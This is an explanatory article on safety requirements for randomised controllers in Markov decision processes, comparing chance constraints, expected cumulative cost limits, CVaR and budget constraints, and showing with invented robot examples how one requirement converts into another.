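# Chance constraints and expected cumulative cost limits as safety requirements, and the certification of randomised control policies

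## Controllers, random outcomes and safety requirements

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly observes a system and chooses what to do next. Examples include thermostats, autopilots and the software that steers a delivery robot. When chance affects the outcome, the same controller can finish one job safely and hit a bystander on the next, so a workable safety requirement limits a probability or an average. A *chance constraint* requires the probability of failure to stay below a stated bound. An *expected cumulative cost limit* requires the average total of the controller's safety costs to stay below a stated amount.

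American rocket launches have to meet limits on both an expected value and a probability. Under *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), an operator may start a flight only if the risks to the public satisfy a list of criteria. In *AC 450.101-1*, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on compliance, collective risk is measured as the expected number of casualties and individual risk as the probability of casualty. An accident with ten casualties adds ten times as much to the expected number as an equally likely accident with one, whereas the probability of casualty for an individual does not take the size of the accident into account.

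A regulator who wants a controller to be safe enough needs to define "safe enough" and check that the controller complies, even though the system is noisy and the controller may itself act at random. In safety validation, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe it, a specification first defines the desired behaviour, and any departure from it is a failure. Checking for failures has become a discipline with its own textbooks, including *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, which covers both the estimation of failure probabilities and formal methods. Checking is harder than it looks, because a controller that fails in one run out of twenty will still get through ten trial runs without a failure about 60% of the time.

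### States, actions and chance

The standard model of such a controller is the Markov decision process (MDP), which dates from the 1950s and is also called discrete-time stochastic control or stochastic dynamic programming. At each time step the system is in some *state*, which for the delivery robot might consist of its position, speed, battery charge and distance from the nearest person. The controller picks an *action* available in that state, such as turning left or braking. The next state is random. On a wet patch, for example, braking may stop the robot nine times in ten and let it slide the tenth time. The probabilities of the possible next states, called *transition probabilities*, depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. This Markov property holds only if the state includes everything relevant. If hot brakes grip less well, for instance, the state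 has to include brake temperature. Each step also brings a *reward*, a number that measures how well the task is going.

An MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a), a distribution μ for the first state s₀, and usually a discount factor γ. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the system moves to state s′ after the controller takes action a in state s. *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and Shwartz) defines the process in much this way for operations research and engineering. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) uses the same components for reinforcement learning, where a program learns to control a system by trial and error.

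A *run* is one complete execution of the controller, from a starting state to the end of the task, written as the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Much of the literature calls it a trajectory or an episode. The number of steps is the *horizon*. A robot that delivers one parcel has a finite horizon, while engineers often use an infinite horizon for a plant meant to run indefinitely.

An infinite horizon is a problem for rewards, whose sum may grow without bound, and a worse one for safety. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that when the disturbances to a system are unbounded, no controller can maintain a given level of safety for all time. For example, if every step carries an unavoidable 0.1% chance of a safety violation, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one violation is 63% after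 1,000 steps and approaches 100% as the number of steps grows. Shen and colleagues therefore require safety over a fixed number of future steps.

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its face value, and the total of a run is

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10 with γ = 0.9 and to 100 with γ = 0.99. One can also read γ as the probability that a run continues after each step, because the expected discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total of a run that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. Discounting needs more care when applied to harms, because the discount factor for a safety cost determines how much late harm counts. A collision at step 50 counts for about half a percent of a collision at the start with γ = 0.9, and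 about 60% with γ = 0.99. Shen and colleagues give safety a discount factor separate from the one for reward.

### Deterministic and randomised policies

A controller chooses its actions according to a rule called its *policy*, written π. A *deterministic* policy prescribes one action in each situation. A *randomised* policy assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a available in situation s, and the controller draws its action from that distribution. For example, in front of a puddle it might go left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. A deterministic policy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action, so allowing randomised policies can add options but never removes any.

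A *mixed* policy draws only once, at the start of the run, when it picks a deterministic rule to follow throughout. The *flipping-based* policy in Shen and colleagues' paper instead tosses a weighted coin at each state to choose between two candidate actions. Both the candidates and the weights vary with the state.

Policies also differ in how much of the past they use. In Feinberg and Shwartz's scheme, the most general policy may depend on the whole history of the run, a Markov policy depends on the current state and the time, and a stationary policy depends on the current state alone. They warn that the terminology is not uniform and that "deterministic" sometimes implies "stationary". Memory matters here because a limit on a whole run also covers what has already happened. For that reason, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) lets the policy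 depend on parameters of the trajectory in addition to the current state. One useful parameter would be whether the robot has already hit something.

A stationary policy and an MDP together fix the probability of every possible run. For a system with finitely many states and actions, the probability that a run begins s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ is

μ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁)

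and longer runs add further factors in the same pattern. The noise of the system sits in μ and P, and the controller's own random choices sit in π. Under a deterministic policy every π factor is 0 or 1, and only the noise remains.

### Safe states and safety costs

Someone has to decide which states are acceptable. Shen and colleagues define the *safe set* using a function g, where a state s is safe when g(s) ≤ 0. If the robot must stay at least half a metre from people, g(s) can be 0.5 minus the distance in metres to the nearest person. The state is then safe at 0.8 metres, where g is −0.3, but unsafe at 0.2 metres, where g is 0.3.

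A *violation* is one time step spent in an unsafe state. A run is a *failure* if it contains at least one violation, and the *failure probability* is the chance that a run is a failure, taken over both the system's noise and the policy's own random choices. A run in which the robot brushes past one pedestrian for a single step has one violation, and a run in which it pushes through a crowd for forty steps has forty, but each run counts as one failure.

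A *safety cost* is a number assigned to each step that measures harm, risk or the use of a scarce resource. The simplest safety cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and its undiscounted sum over a run is the number of violations. Safety costs can also be graded, such as the force of an impact. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car whose total energy use on the way to the next charging point must not exceed what the battery holds.

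Safety costs stay separate from the reward. In the model from *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025), taking action a in state s incurs a running cost c(s, a) and K further costs d¹(s, a), …, dᴷ(s, a), each with its own expected discounted total. A designer can therefore track money, collisions and battery charge separately.

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find four meanings of "safe" in the reinforcement learning literature: consistent performance, respect for constraints, an objective that matches what people really want, and readiness to accept human intervention. Failure bounds and cost limits concern only respect for constraints, so a controller can satisfy them and still pursue an objective that nobody wants.

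### What to maximise and what must hold

The reward defines the *objective*, the quantity the designer wants to maximise, which is usually the expected discounted total over runs, J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]. The *requirement* is a condition the policy must satisfy however much reward it earns. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) describes the chance-constrained version of an MDP as maximising reward subject to a bound on the probability of failure. A policy is *feasible* if it meets every requirement, and *optimal* if it is feasible and no other feasible policy does better on the objective.

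Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each failure does not replace a safety requirement. The resulting failure probability depends on how much reward the available shortcuts offer, which the regulator did not choose. Suppose the penalty is 100 points. A shortcut that adds 2 percentage points to the failure probability then lowers the expected total by 2 points, so a controller that maximises the expected total will take the shortcut whenever it adds more than 2 points of reward. The designer can adjust the penalty until the failure probability is acceptable, but is then using the penalty to meet a limit.

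Explicit limits make the calculation harder. For a single objective over a finite horizon, dynamic programming starts at the last step, finds the best action in each state, and works backwards. This works because the best action now depends only on the values of the states that follow. That no longer holds when there is a limit on the whole run, because whether the robot may take a small risk at one corner depends on how much risk it will run at the others. According to Ayton and Williams, this coupling is why earlier solution methods needed strong heuristics or could handle only relatively small problems, with up to millions of states. Feinberg and Shwartz consider linear and convex programming more natural than dynamic programming for problems with several criteria.

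### A robot with two routes

This invented example is small enough to work by hand. A delivery robot carries one parcel per run from a depot to a customer. It commits to one of two routes before it leaves.

| Route | Runs that are failures | Average reward per run |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1% | 10 |
| Fast | 9% | 20 |

The rewards are averages over all runs on the route, including failed ones. The regulator requires a failure probability of at most 5%, and the operator wants to earn as much as possible within that limit. Of the two deterministic policies, always cautious and always fast, only the first is feasible. The robot may also choose its route at random at the depot, which is a mixed policy.

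### Where the two requirements come from

Charnes, Cooper and Symonds devised the first chance constraint for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil when demand depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the three men first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game. The solution of such a game guards against the worst that an all-knowing enemy could do, which seemed a poor description of weather. The company's policy was also to supply all demand, but some weather would create more demand than it could possibly meet, and an investigation found that this had already happened several times. The company needed a rule that would almost always hold, so they wrote the policy as a constraint that had to be met with a specified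 probability.

*Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented the approach as a way to find decision rules for planning over time under uncertainty. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) described it as allowing breaches of a constraint up to specified probability limits.

The 1972 paper already distinguishes between individual and joint chance constraints, which is important for safety. A planner with several constraints can require each one to hold with its own given probability, or require all of them to hold together with a given probability. For the robot, the first would limit the chance of a violation at each step, and the second would limit the chance of any violation in the whole run. Charnes and colleagues also allowed for randomised rules by treating the controller's random draw as one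 more random variable, sampled just before the decision.

Expected cost limits come from work on MDPs with side conditions. *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* showed how to write a finite-horizon decision problem as a linear programme, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints. This makes it possible to handle large numbers of side constraints that would make dynamic programming impractical. Derman and Veinott (1972), in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, gave an algorithm for minimising long-run average cost under linear conditions on the expected state-action frequencies, which are how often, on average, the controller takes each action in each state. A limit on an expected cost is such a condition, because the expected cost is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the cost of its state and action. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov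 Decision Processes* (1999) became the standard treatment. It typically considers a controller with several goals at once, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput.

Neither tradition began with physical danger, but safe reinforcement learning has adopted both. Shen and colleagues describe expected cumulative constraints as the usual first choice in that field. They consider a joint chance constraint the better representation for finite missions, such as drone flights and planetary exploration, where the vehicle must stay safe throughout with high probability.

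## Expected cost limits and chance constraints defined

### The expected cumulative cost limit

An *expected cumulative cost limit* caps the total safety cost of a run, averaged over runs. For a run with steps 0 to H, a safety cost c and a safety discount factor γ_c, a policy meets the limit ξ if

E[c(s₀, a₀) + γ_c c(s₁, a₁) + … + γ_cᴴ c(s_H, a_H)] ≤ ξ

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this as the first of seven formulations from the literature. Setting γ_c = 1 removes the discounting, so late harm counts as much as early harm. If the cost is also 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, the limit caps the average number of violations per run.

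If an operator limits the delivery robot to an average of two violations per run, a robot that brushes past someone for two steps in every run complies, and so does one that makes 99 clean deliveries and spends 200 steps pushing through a crowd on the hundredth. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a limit allows violations in every run as long as their amount stays under the threshold, and they consider it generally unsuitable for safety-critical applications. Discounting also weakens the limit, because later violations count for less. With γ_c = 0.9, a robot that is certain to hit someone at step 50 but otherwise behaves perfectly satisfies a limit of 0.05.

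### Why expected costs are the usual choice

Wachi and colleagues' table of representative algorithms lists 22 works that use an expected cumulative cost limit and four that use a joint chance constraint. Expected cost limits are more common mainly because they are mathematically convenient. Expected cost, like expected reward, is a sum with one term per step, so methods built for rewards also work for costs.

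One such method is linear programming over state-action frequencies. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the controller takes action a in state s, and suppose that reward and cost share one discount factor γ. The expected total reward, the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, is then linear in x, and so is the expected total cost. The numbers x must also be consistent with how the system moves, which means that for every state s′

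Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

The left side is the expected discounted number of visits to s′. The right side is the probability of starting in s′ plus the expected discounted number of arrivals there. These equations are linear too, so finding the best policy is a linear programme whenever the transition probabilities are known. A system with 1,000 states and five actions has 5,000 unknowns and 1,000 balance equations, and the safety limit adds one more constraint. In state s, the resulting policy takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, ·) over all actions.

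*Lagrange multipliers* are a second method, which also works when the system is too large for a linear programme or the transition probabilities are unknown. The designer sets a penalty λ for each unit of safety cost and looks for the policy that maximises the expected total of r − λc. For any fixed λ this is an ordinary MDP without constraints. An outer loop then raises λ if the average cost exceeds the limit and lowers it if the average cost is below the limit, so the designer doesn't have to tune the penalty by hand. According to Wachi and colleagues, many well-known algorithms, such as constrained policy optimization (CPO), build on the expected cumulative form.

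Expected costs are also easier to learn from. A learning program improves its policy by estimating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters. Chen and Paternain explain that the gradient of a whole-run failure probability depends on every step of the run, which makes estimates from sampled runs very noisy when runs are long. Methods for cumulative costs give steadier estimates, but a cumulative cost is a somewhat different quantity from the failure probability.

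These advantages have no bearing on whether an average is the right measure of a particular harm. The limit also applies to one fixed policy, whereas a learning program keeps changing its policy. Wachi and colleagues therefore distinguish algorithms that guarantee safety throughout training from those that aim to meet the requirement only once learning has converged. Methods for cumulative costs are usually of the second kind, and a robot trained with one on real pavements may exceed the limit many times before it learns to comply.

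### Stage-wise and window chance constraints

A *stage-wise chance constraint* bounds the probability of a violation at each single time step:

P(s_t is unsafe) ≤ α for every t from 0 to H

If 10,000 robots all set off at the same moment and α = 1%, at most about 100 of them should be in an unsafe state at any instant. Wachi and colleagues' fourth formulation caps the expected safety cost at each step. It becomes a stage-wise chance constraint when the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, because the expected cost is then the probability of a violation.

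A stage-wise constraint allows different robots to be in violation at different steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps and every robot has exactly one violation, at a step picked at random. About 1% of the robots are in violation at each step, as the constraint allows, yet every run fails.

A *window chance constraint* looks ahead from the present state. In the form that Shen and colleagues use, it reads

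P(s_{k+1}, …, s_{k+T} are all safe | s_k is safe) ≥ 1 − α for every k = 0, 1, 2, …

and it must hold from every safe state. Whenever the robot is in a safe state, in other words, the chance of any violation during the next T steps must be at most α. Shen and colleagues call this a joint chance constraint, since it covers T steps together, but it does not cover a whole run that lasts longer than T.

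The phrase "per-step chance constraint" can refer to either form, because a stage-wise constraint bounds a probability at each step and a window constraint applies again at each step. The two forms differ even when the window is one step long. Suppose 1% of runs lead the robot into a narrow alley at step 10. The alley counts as safe, but from there the robot always hits someone at step 11. A stage-wise constraint with α = 1% permits this, since only 1% of all runs are in violation at step 11. A window constraint with T = 1 and the same α forbids it, because the chance of a violation from the alley is 100%.

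A policy can also satisfy the window constraint but violate the stage-wise one. Consider a robot that has a 1% chance of toppling over at each step and cannot get up again. It satisfies the window constraint with T = 1 and α = 1%, because from any upright state the chance of a violation at the next step is 1%. After 100 steps, however, 63% of such robots have fallen, far more than a stage-wise limit of 1% allows. The window constraint no longer restricts a robot that has fallen, because the condition "s_k is safe" is false.

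A window constraint that looks strict can still allow a high probability of violation over a long run. With α = 1% and T = 10, a run of 1,000 steps divides into 100 consecutive windows. A robot that starts in a safe state gets through the first window without a violation with probability at least 0.99. It is then in a safe state again, so the same bound applies to the next window. The probability of completing all 1,000 steps without a violation is therefore at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A particular robot may do better, but one with a constant risk of about 0.1% per step satisfies the constraint and has exactly this probability of survival. Guaranteeing 95% survival over 1,000 steps with the same window would require an α of about 0.05%.

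The words "from every safe state" may also make the window form stricter than the designer intends. If the robot must keep half a metre from people, it is still in a safe state at 51 centimetres from someone walking briskly towards it. There may then be no action that prevents a violation at the next step, in which case no policy satisfies the constraint. The designer then has to shrink the safe set to exclude positions from which a violation is nearly unavoidable.

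### Joint chance constraints

A *joint chance constraint* bounds the failure probability of the whole run:

P(s_t is unsafe for at least one t from 0 to H) ≤ α

The 5% limit in the two-route example has this form. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) prefer such constraints for tasks of finite length, as do Shen and colleagues.

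A joint constraint does not limit what happens after the first violation, since the run already counts as a failure. In a simulation by Schmid and colleagues, a vehicle had to stay out of a forbidden area with probability 0.9. Under the policy that was optimal for the joint constraint, once the vehicle had strayed into the area, it drove on through it. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, keep the constraint but minimise the expected cost of the safe runs only, so that low-cost runs that end in failure no longer improve a policy's objective.

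#### Infinite horizons

Over an infinite horizon, a joint constraint is often impossible to satisfy, because even small risks eventually add up to near-certain failure. Schmid and colleagues give this as the reason stage-wise constraints are popular for infinite-horizon problems, especially in *model predictive control*, where the controller plans a short distance ahead, takes the first planned action and then plans again. A stage-wise or window constraint can be met indefinitely because it limits only the risk at each step or in each window, even if eventual failure is nearly certain.

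A robot that parks for good after its last delivery is one exception. It adds no further risk, so its failure probability can stay below 5% indefinitely. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) studies joint constraints over an infinite horizon. It says that these have received much less attention than the finite case, and that computing a policy for them without conservative approximations is still an open challenge.

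#### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

Dynamic programming works backwards in time and stores one number for each state and time, the best total reward that the controller can still achieve from there. An expected cost limit fits this scheme because a multiplier λ can convert the safety cost at each step into a deduction from that step's reward. A stage-wise constraint also fits, with a separate multiplier for each step.

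Under a joint constraint, the deduction no longer splits into one term per step. Schmid and colleagues represent the safety of a run as a product of indicators, one per step, each equal to 1 if the state at that step is safe and 0 if it is not. The product is 1 only if every state in the run is safe. In dynamic programming, the final reward must depend only on the final state, but this product depends on the whole run.

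Suppose the robot has reached the last corner of its route, where a shortcut would earn 2 extra points but carries a 10% chance of a violation, and the penalty for a failure is 50 points. If the run has been clean so far, the shortcut loses an expected 5 points to the penalty and is not worth taking. If the robot has already hit someone, another violation adds no penalty, so the shortcut is the better choice. The best action and the value at this state and time therefore depend on whether a violation has already occurred, and a single stored number cannot be right for both cases. Schmid and colleagues restore the method by adding a safety flag to the state, a yes/no variable that records whether a violation has already occurred.

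The failure probability by itself causes no such difficulty. The chance of staying safe from a given state onwards is zero if that state is unsafe, and otherwise it is the average of the same chance over the possible next states. One number per state is enough, because a failed run scores zero whatever happens later. The difficulty arises when this probability is combined with a reward that the robot keeps earning after it fails. Schmid and colleagues list two other difficulties that stage-wise and joint constraints share. The probabilities involve integrals over many variables, which are hard to evaluate, and the set of solutions that satisfy the constraint is generally not convex, so a weighted average of two acceptable solutions may violate the constraint.

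#### Between violations and failures

Chen and Paternain define a family of constraints that ranges from the expected cumulative limit to the joint chance constraint. For a chosen N, they count the stretches of N + 1 consecutive steps in which every state is safe, and require the expected count to reach a threshold. With N = 0, each stretch is a single step, so the constraint sets a minimum for the expected number of safe steps. With N = H, the only stretch is the entire run, so the expected count is the probability that the run contains no violation.

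For an intermediate value such as N = 2, a run of ten steps contains eight stretches of three steps. One violation in the middle of the run makes three of these stretches unsafe, and three violations in a row make five unsafe. With N = 0, the counts are one and three, in proportion to the number of violations. With N = 9, the whole run is a single stretch, so the count is one in both cases. As N grows, the count depends less on how long an unsafe episode lasts and more on whether one occurs.

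Chen and Paternain introduced the family mainly to make learning easier, since a smaller N gives less noisy gradients. In simulated driving tasks, they report that a suitable N balanced reward and safety better than either extreme.

### Averages over starting states

A failure bound can apply to each starting state separately or to the average over all of them. The separate version requires P(failure | s₀ = s) ≤ α for every starting state s. The averaged version draws the starting state from the distribution μ and requires only that

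E[P(failure | s₀)] ≤ α

Suppose the robot starts 90% of its runs from a depot on a quiet street, where 1% of runs fail, and the other 10% from a depot next to a school, where 41% fail. The average failure probability is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, so the robot meets a 5% limit on the average, even though children at the school face a risk about eight times as high. The average also depends on how the runs are split between the depots. If the operator moves another 10% of all runs to the depot by the school, the failure probability rises to 9%, although the policy is the same.

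Published definitions differ in how they treat the starting state, often without comment. Wachi and colleagues average over the starting distribution, whereas Schmid and colleagues define their joint constraint for one given starting state. Shen and colleagues use both versions. Their theory imposes the constraint at every safe state, but their training uses an average over starting states because the existing software they build on does. A reader comparing two guarantees of "95% safety" therefore needs to check whether each holds from every starting state or only on average. The same distinction applies to expected cost limits.

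### Budgets for the total cost

Three of the seven formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues require safety with probability 1. One limits the total safety cost of a run, another keeps the cost of each step below a fixed cap, and the third lets that cap change over time, as a speed limit does along a road. Wachi and colleagues observe that such requirements usually lead to greater safety but lower reward. These requirements may be impossible to meet when the disturbances are unbounded.

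A *budget-exceedance constraint* relaxes the first of these by allowing a small share of runs to go over budget:

P(c(s₀, a₀) + γ_c c(s₁, a₁) + γ_c² c(s₂, a₂) + … > B) ≤ α

Here B is the budget and α is the share of runs that may exceed it. With α = 0, the constraint becomes the probability-1 requirement again. If each violation has cost 1, costs are undiscounted and the budget is less than 1, a single violation exceeds the budget, so the constraint is a joint chance constraint. A larger budget suits harms that are tolerable in small amounts. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) gives crew-hours in a maintenance schedule and a patient's lifetime dose limit as examples.

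Kim and Jang stress that two strategies with the same expected cost can exceed a budget at very different rates. In their experiments, several strategies had an average cost within the budget but exceeded it more than a fifth of the time. They also prove that the probability of an overrun, unlike the expected cost, cannot be split up by stage. For example, suppose a task has a budget of 15 and two stages, each costing either 0 or 10 with equal probability, so the expected total is 10. If the stages are independent, the total exceeds the budget 25% of the time. If both stages always cost the same, it does so 50% of the time, and if exactly one stage always costs 10, it never does. Each stage has the same cost distribution in all three cases. Kim and Jang therefore evaluate each strategy as a whole and choose the best from a finite list of candidates.

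A controller can also keep track of how much of the budget is left. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, the state, the remaining budget and the time are enough to calculate the probability of an overrun. This probability is the average, over the possible next states, of the probability of an overrun given the next state and the budget left at that point, so it can again be calculated backwards. To keep the number of cases finite, the method rounds the initial budget down and every cost up, so rounding can make the controller too cautious but never too lax. The method also stops counting costs after a fixed number of steps, when all later discounted costs can total no more than a set allowance, and it subtracts this allowance from the budget in advance.

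The method learns from sampled transitions, each of which shows where the system went after a given action in a given state. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is

|S| |A| × [1/((1 − γ)³e²) + 1/((1 − γ)m²)]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, e is the shortfall in reward that the designer will accept, and m is a safety margin in the probability of an overrun. Halving the margin quadruples the second term. The paper also proves that no method can manage with substantially fewer samples in the worst case. These results have conditions attached: they cover deterministic policies only, each action may lead to only a limited number of next states, and the method relies on a separate solver for a planning problem that may take very long to solve.

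The paper's main test used a simulated power network with a battery, in which at most 15% of runs were allowed to exceed a budget for overloaded lines. With 5,000 samples for every pair of state and action, the method chose the best permitted deterministic policy in all 60 trials. An expected cost limit strict enough to guarantee the same 15% would have reduced the achievable reward by about 0.2%, so the choice of constraint made little difference to reward on this network.

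### Conditional value-at-risk

A budget-exceedance constraint treats all overruns alike, whether a run goes over by a hair or by a factor of a hundred. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) takes the size of the overrun into account. For a chosen fraction β, it is the average total cost of the worst β of runs, for example the worst 5%, and the requirement is that this average stay below a limit. If C is the total cost of a run, the formula is

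CVaR_β(C) = min over z of { z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / β }

The number z is a cost threshold. The formula takes the average amount by which costs exceed z, multiplies it by 1/β because only a fraction β of runs lies in the tail, and adds the result to z. The smallest value over all choices of z is the average cost of the worst runs.

The invented policies in this table all have the same expected cost.

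| Policy | Total cost in 100 typical runs | Average cost | Runs over a budget of 5 | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 in every run | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Bumpy | 10 in ten runs, 0 in the rest | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| Catastrophic | 100 in one run, 0 in the rest | 1 | 1% | 20 |

Either both policies meet an expected cost limit or neither does. A rule that at most 5% of runs may exceed a budget of 5 permits the catastrophic policy and rejects the bumpy one, while a CVaR limit of 15 does the opposite. When harm grows with cost, as with the force of a collision, the CVaR limit seems more sensible.

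CVaR is still an average, so it can hide a very costly run within the tail. A policy with a cost of 20 in five runs out of a hundred has the same CVaR as the catastrophic policy, whose worst run is five times as costly. CVaR is also harder to optimise than an expected total cost, because it depends on the distribution of the whole run's cost. Kim and Jang trace its use in sequential problems to Bäuerle and Ott (2011) and Chow and colleagues (2018). Bäuerle and Ott minimised it, under the name average value-at-risk, by adding information to the state. Chow and colleagues used it as a constraint on the cumulative cost.

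## Converting one requirement into the other

A regulator may state a safety requirement as a maximum failure probability, but most training algorithms accept only a limit on expected cost. The designer then needs a cost limit that guarantees the required failure probability. Such a limit always exists, but it can be almost exactly right or a hundred times too strict, depending on how the controller fails.

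### Boole's inequality

*Boole's inequality*, also known as the union bound, states that the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. With two events, the sum counts the cases where both occur twice, so it can be too large but never too small. For a run there is one event per time step, namely that the state at that step is unsafe. If N is the number of violations in the run, then

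P(N ≥ 1) ≤ P(s₀ is unsafe) + P(s₁ is unsafe) + … + P(s_H is unsafe) = E[N]

The expected number of violations, E[N], equals the sum of the probabilities of being unsafe at each step, because each step adds 1 to N if its state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. This holds even if the violations are not independent. The probability of at least one violation is at most E[N], so a limit of 0.05 on the expected undiscounted number of violations guarantees a failure probability of at most 5%.

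Wachi and colleagues call this kind of replacement a *conservative approximation*, meaning that every policy that meets the new constraint also meets the old one. Their proof draws on *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2015).

Conversely, a run of 100 steps contains at most 100 violations, so E[N] is at most 100 times the failure probability, and a policy that fails in 5% of runs can average up to five violations per run. A limit of 0.05 on E[N] guarantees a failure probability of at most 5%, while a limit of 5 permits every policy that meets that bound and many that do not. Shen and colleagues treat the cumulative limit as the stricter requirement, whereas *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as a more lenient form of the probabilistic one. These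 descriptions only appear to conflict, since either can be true depending on the limit.

### Two controllers with the same expected cost

Runs without violations contribute nothing to E[N], so E[N] equals the failure probability multiplied by the average number of violations in a failed run. Rearranged, this gives an exact relation:

P(N ≥ 1) = E[N] / E[N | N ≥ 1]

The denominator is the factor by which E[N] overstates the failure probability. It is at least 1, which gives a second proof of Boole's inequality.

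Two hypothetical controllers each perform a task of 100 steps. Controller A has a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step, independently of the other steps. Controller B has a violation at every step in 0.1% of runs and no violations in the rest.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a violation at each step | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected number of violations per run | 0.1 | 0.1 |
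| Average number of violations in a failed run | 1.05 | 100 |
| Failure probability | 9.5% | 0.1% |

Neither a stage-wise chance constraint nor a limit on the expected number of violations can distinguish these controllers. Suppose the regulator requires a failure probability of at most 5%, and the designer enforces it with a limit of 0.05 on E[N]. This limit correctly rules out A, but it also rules out B, which fails 50 times less often than the regulator allows. Raising the limit to 0.1 would allow both.

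To meet the limit of 0.05, A has to halve its risk per step, after which it fails in 4.9% of runs, just under the permitted 5%. B has to reduce its failure probability to 0.05%, a hundredth of what the regulator allows. The converted limit is therefore only slightly stricter than the regulator's requirement when violations are brief and isolated, but much stricter when a controller tends to keep violating the constraint once it has started.

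Schmid and colleagues note that approximations based on Boole's inequality are known to be conservative, especially over long horizons. The bound is loose when one failure causes many violations. For example, if a robot falls at a random moment and cannot get up, a failed run of 100 steps contains about 50 violations on average, and a failed run of 1,000 steps about 500. The bound is close when violations are isolated and the risk is low. Independent violations with an expected number of 0.05 give a failure probability of at least 4.8%, however long the run.

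If failed runs average 50 violations, multiplying the probability limit by 50 to get a cost limit would be a mistake, because that average belongs to the current policy, which the training algorithm can change. With an allowance of 2.5 violations per run, the algorithm could find a policy with two or three brief violations in every run. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* recommends constraining the probability directly, and derives bounds indicating that this gives a better trade-off between reward and safety.

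### Dividing the risk among the steps

Boole's inequality also converts stage-wise constraints into a joint one. If the probability of a violation at step t is at most αₜ, and the αₜ add up to α, then the probability of any violation during the run is at most α. For example, dividing 5% equally over 100 steps allows 0.05% per step.

Equal shares are wasteful if most of the danger is at one step. If the delivery robot has to cross a busy road at one step, the designer might allow 3% for the crossing and divide the other 2% among the remaining 99 steps. This is called *risk allocation* in a Tech Briefs summary of work by Masahiro Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Their method restates the joint constraint as a limit on an expected sum with one term per step, so the optimisation determines how the risk is divided. A Lagrange multiplier then moves the limit into the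 objective, and standard dynamic programming can solve the resulting problem.

### Discounted costs

Boole's inequality concerns the undiscounted number of violations, but many algorithms discount safety costs, and a discounted total can be smaller than the failure probability. The designer can compensate by lowering the limit. Over the next T steps, every violation has a weight of at least γ_cᵀ, and violations after step T can only add to the total. Therefore

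γ_c P(s₁ is unsafe) + γ_c² P(s₂ is unsafe) + … ≥ γ_cᵀ × P(at least one violation in steps 1 to T)

If the discounted total on the left is at most αγ_cᵀ, the probability of a violation in those T steps is at most α. This limit implies the window chance constraint if it holds from every safe state.

How much the discounted limit must be tightened depends on T and the discount factor. With γ_c = 0.995 and T = 30, the factor γ_cᵀ is 0.86, so a 5% bound on the probability of violation requires a discounted limit of 0.043. With T = 1,000, the factor is 0.0067 and the limit is 0.00033. For a single starting state, no looser limit is sufficient in general, because a robot whose only possible violation comes at step T, with probability just above α, breaks the chance constraint with a discounted cost just above αγ_cᵀ.

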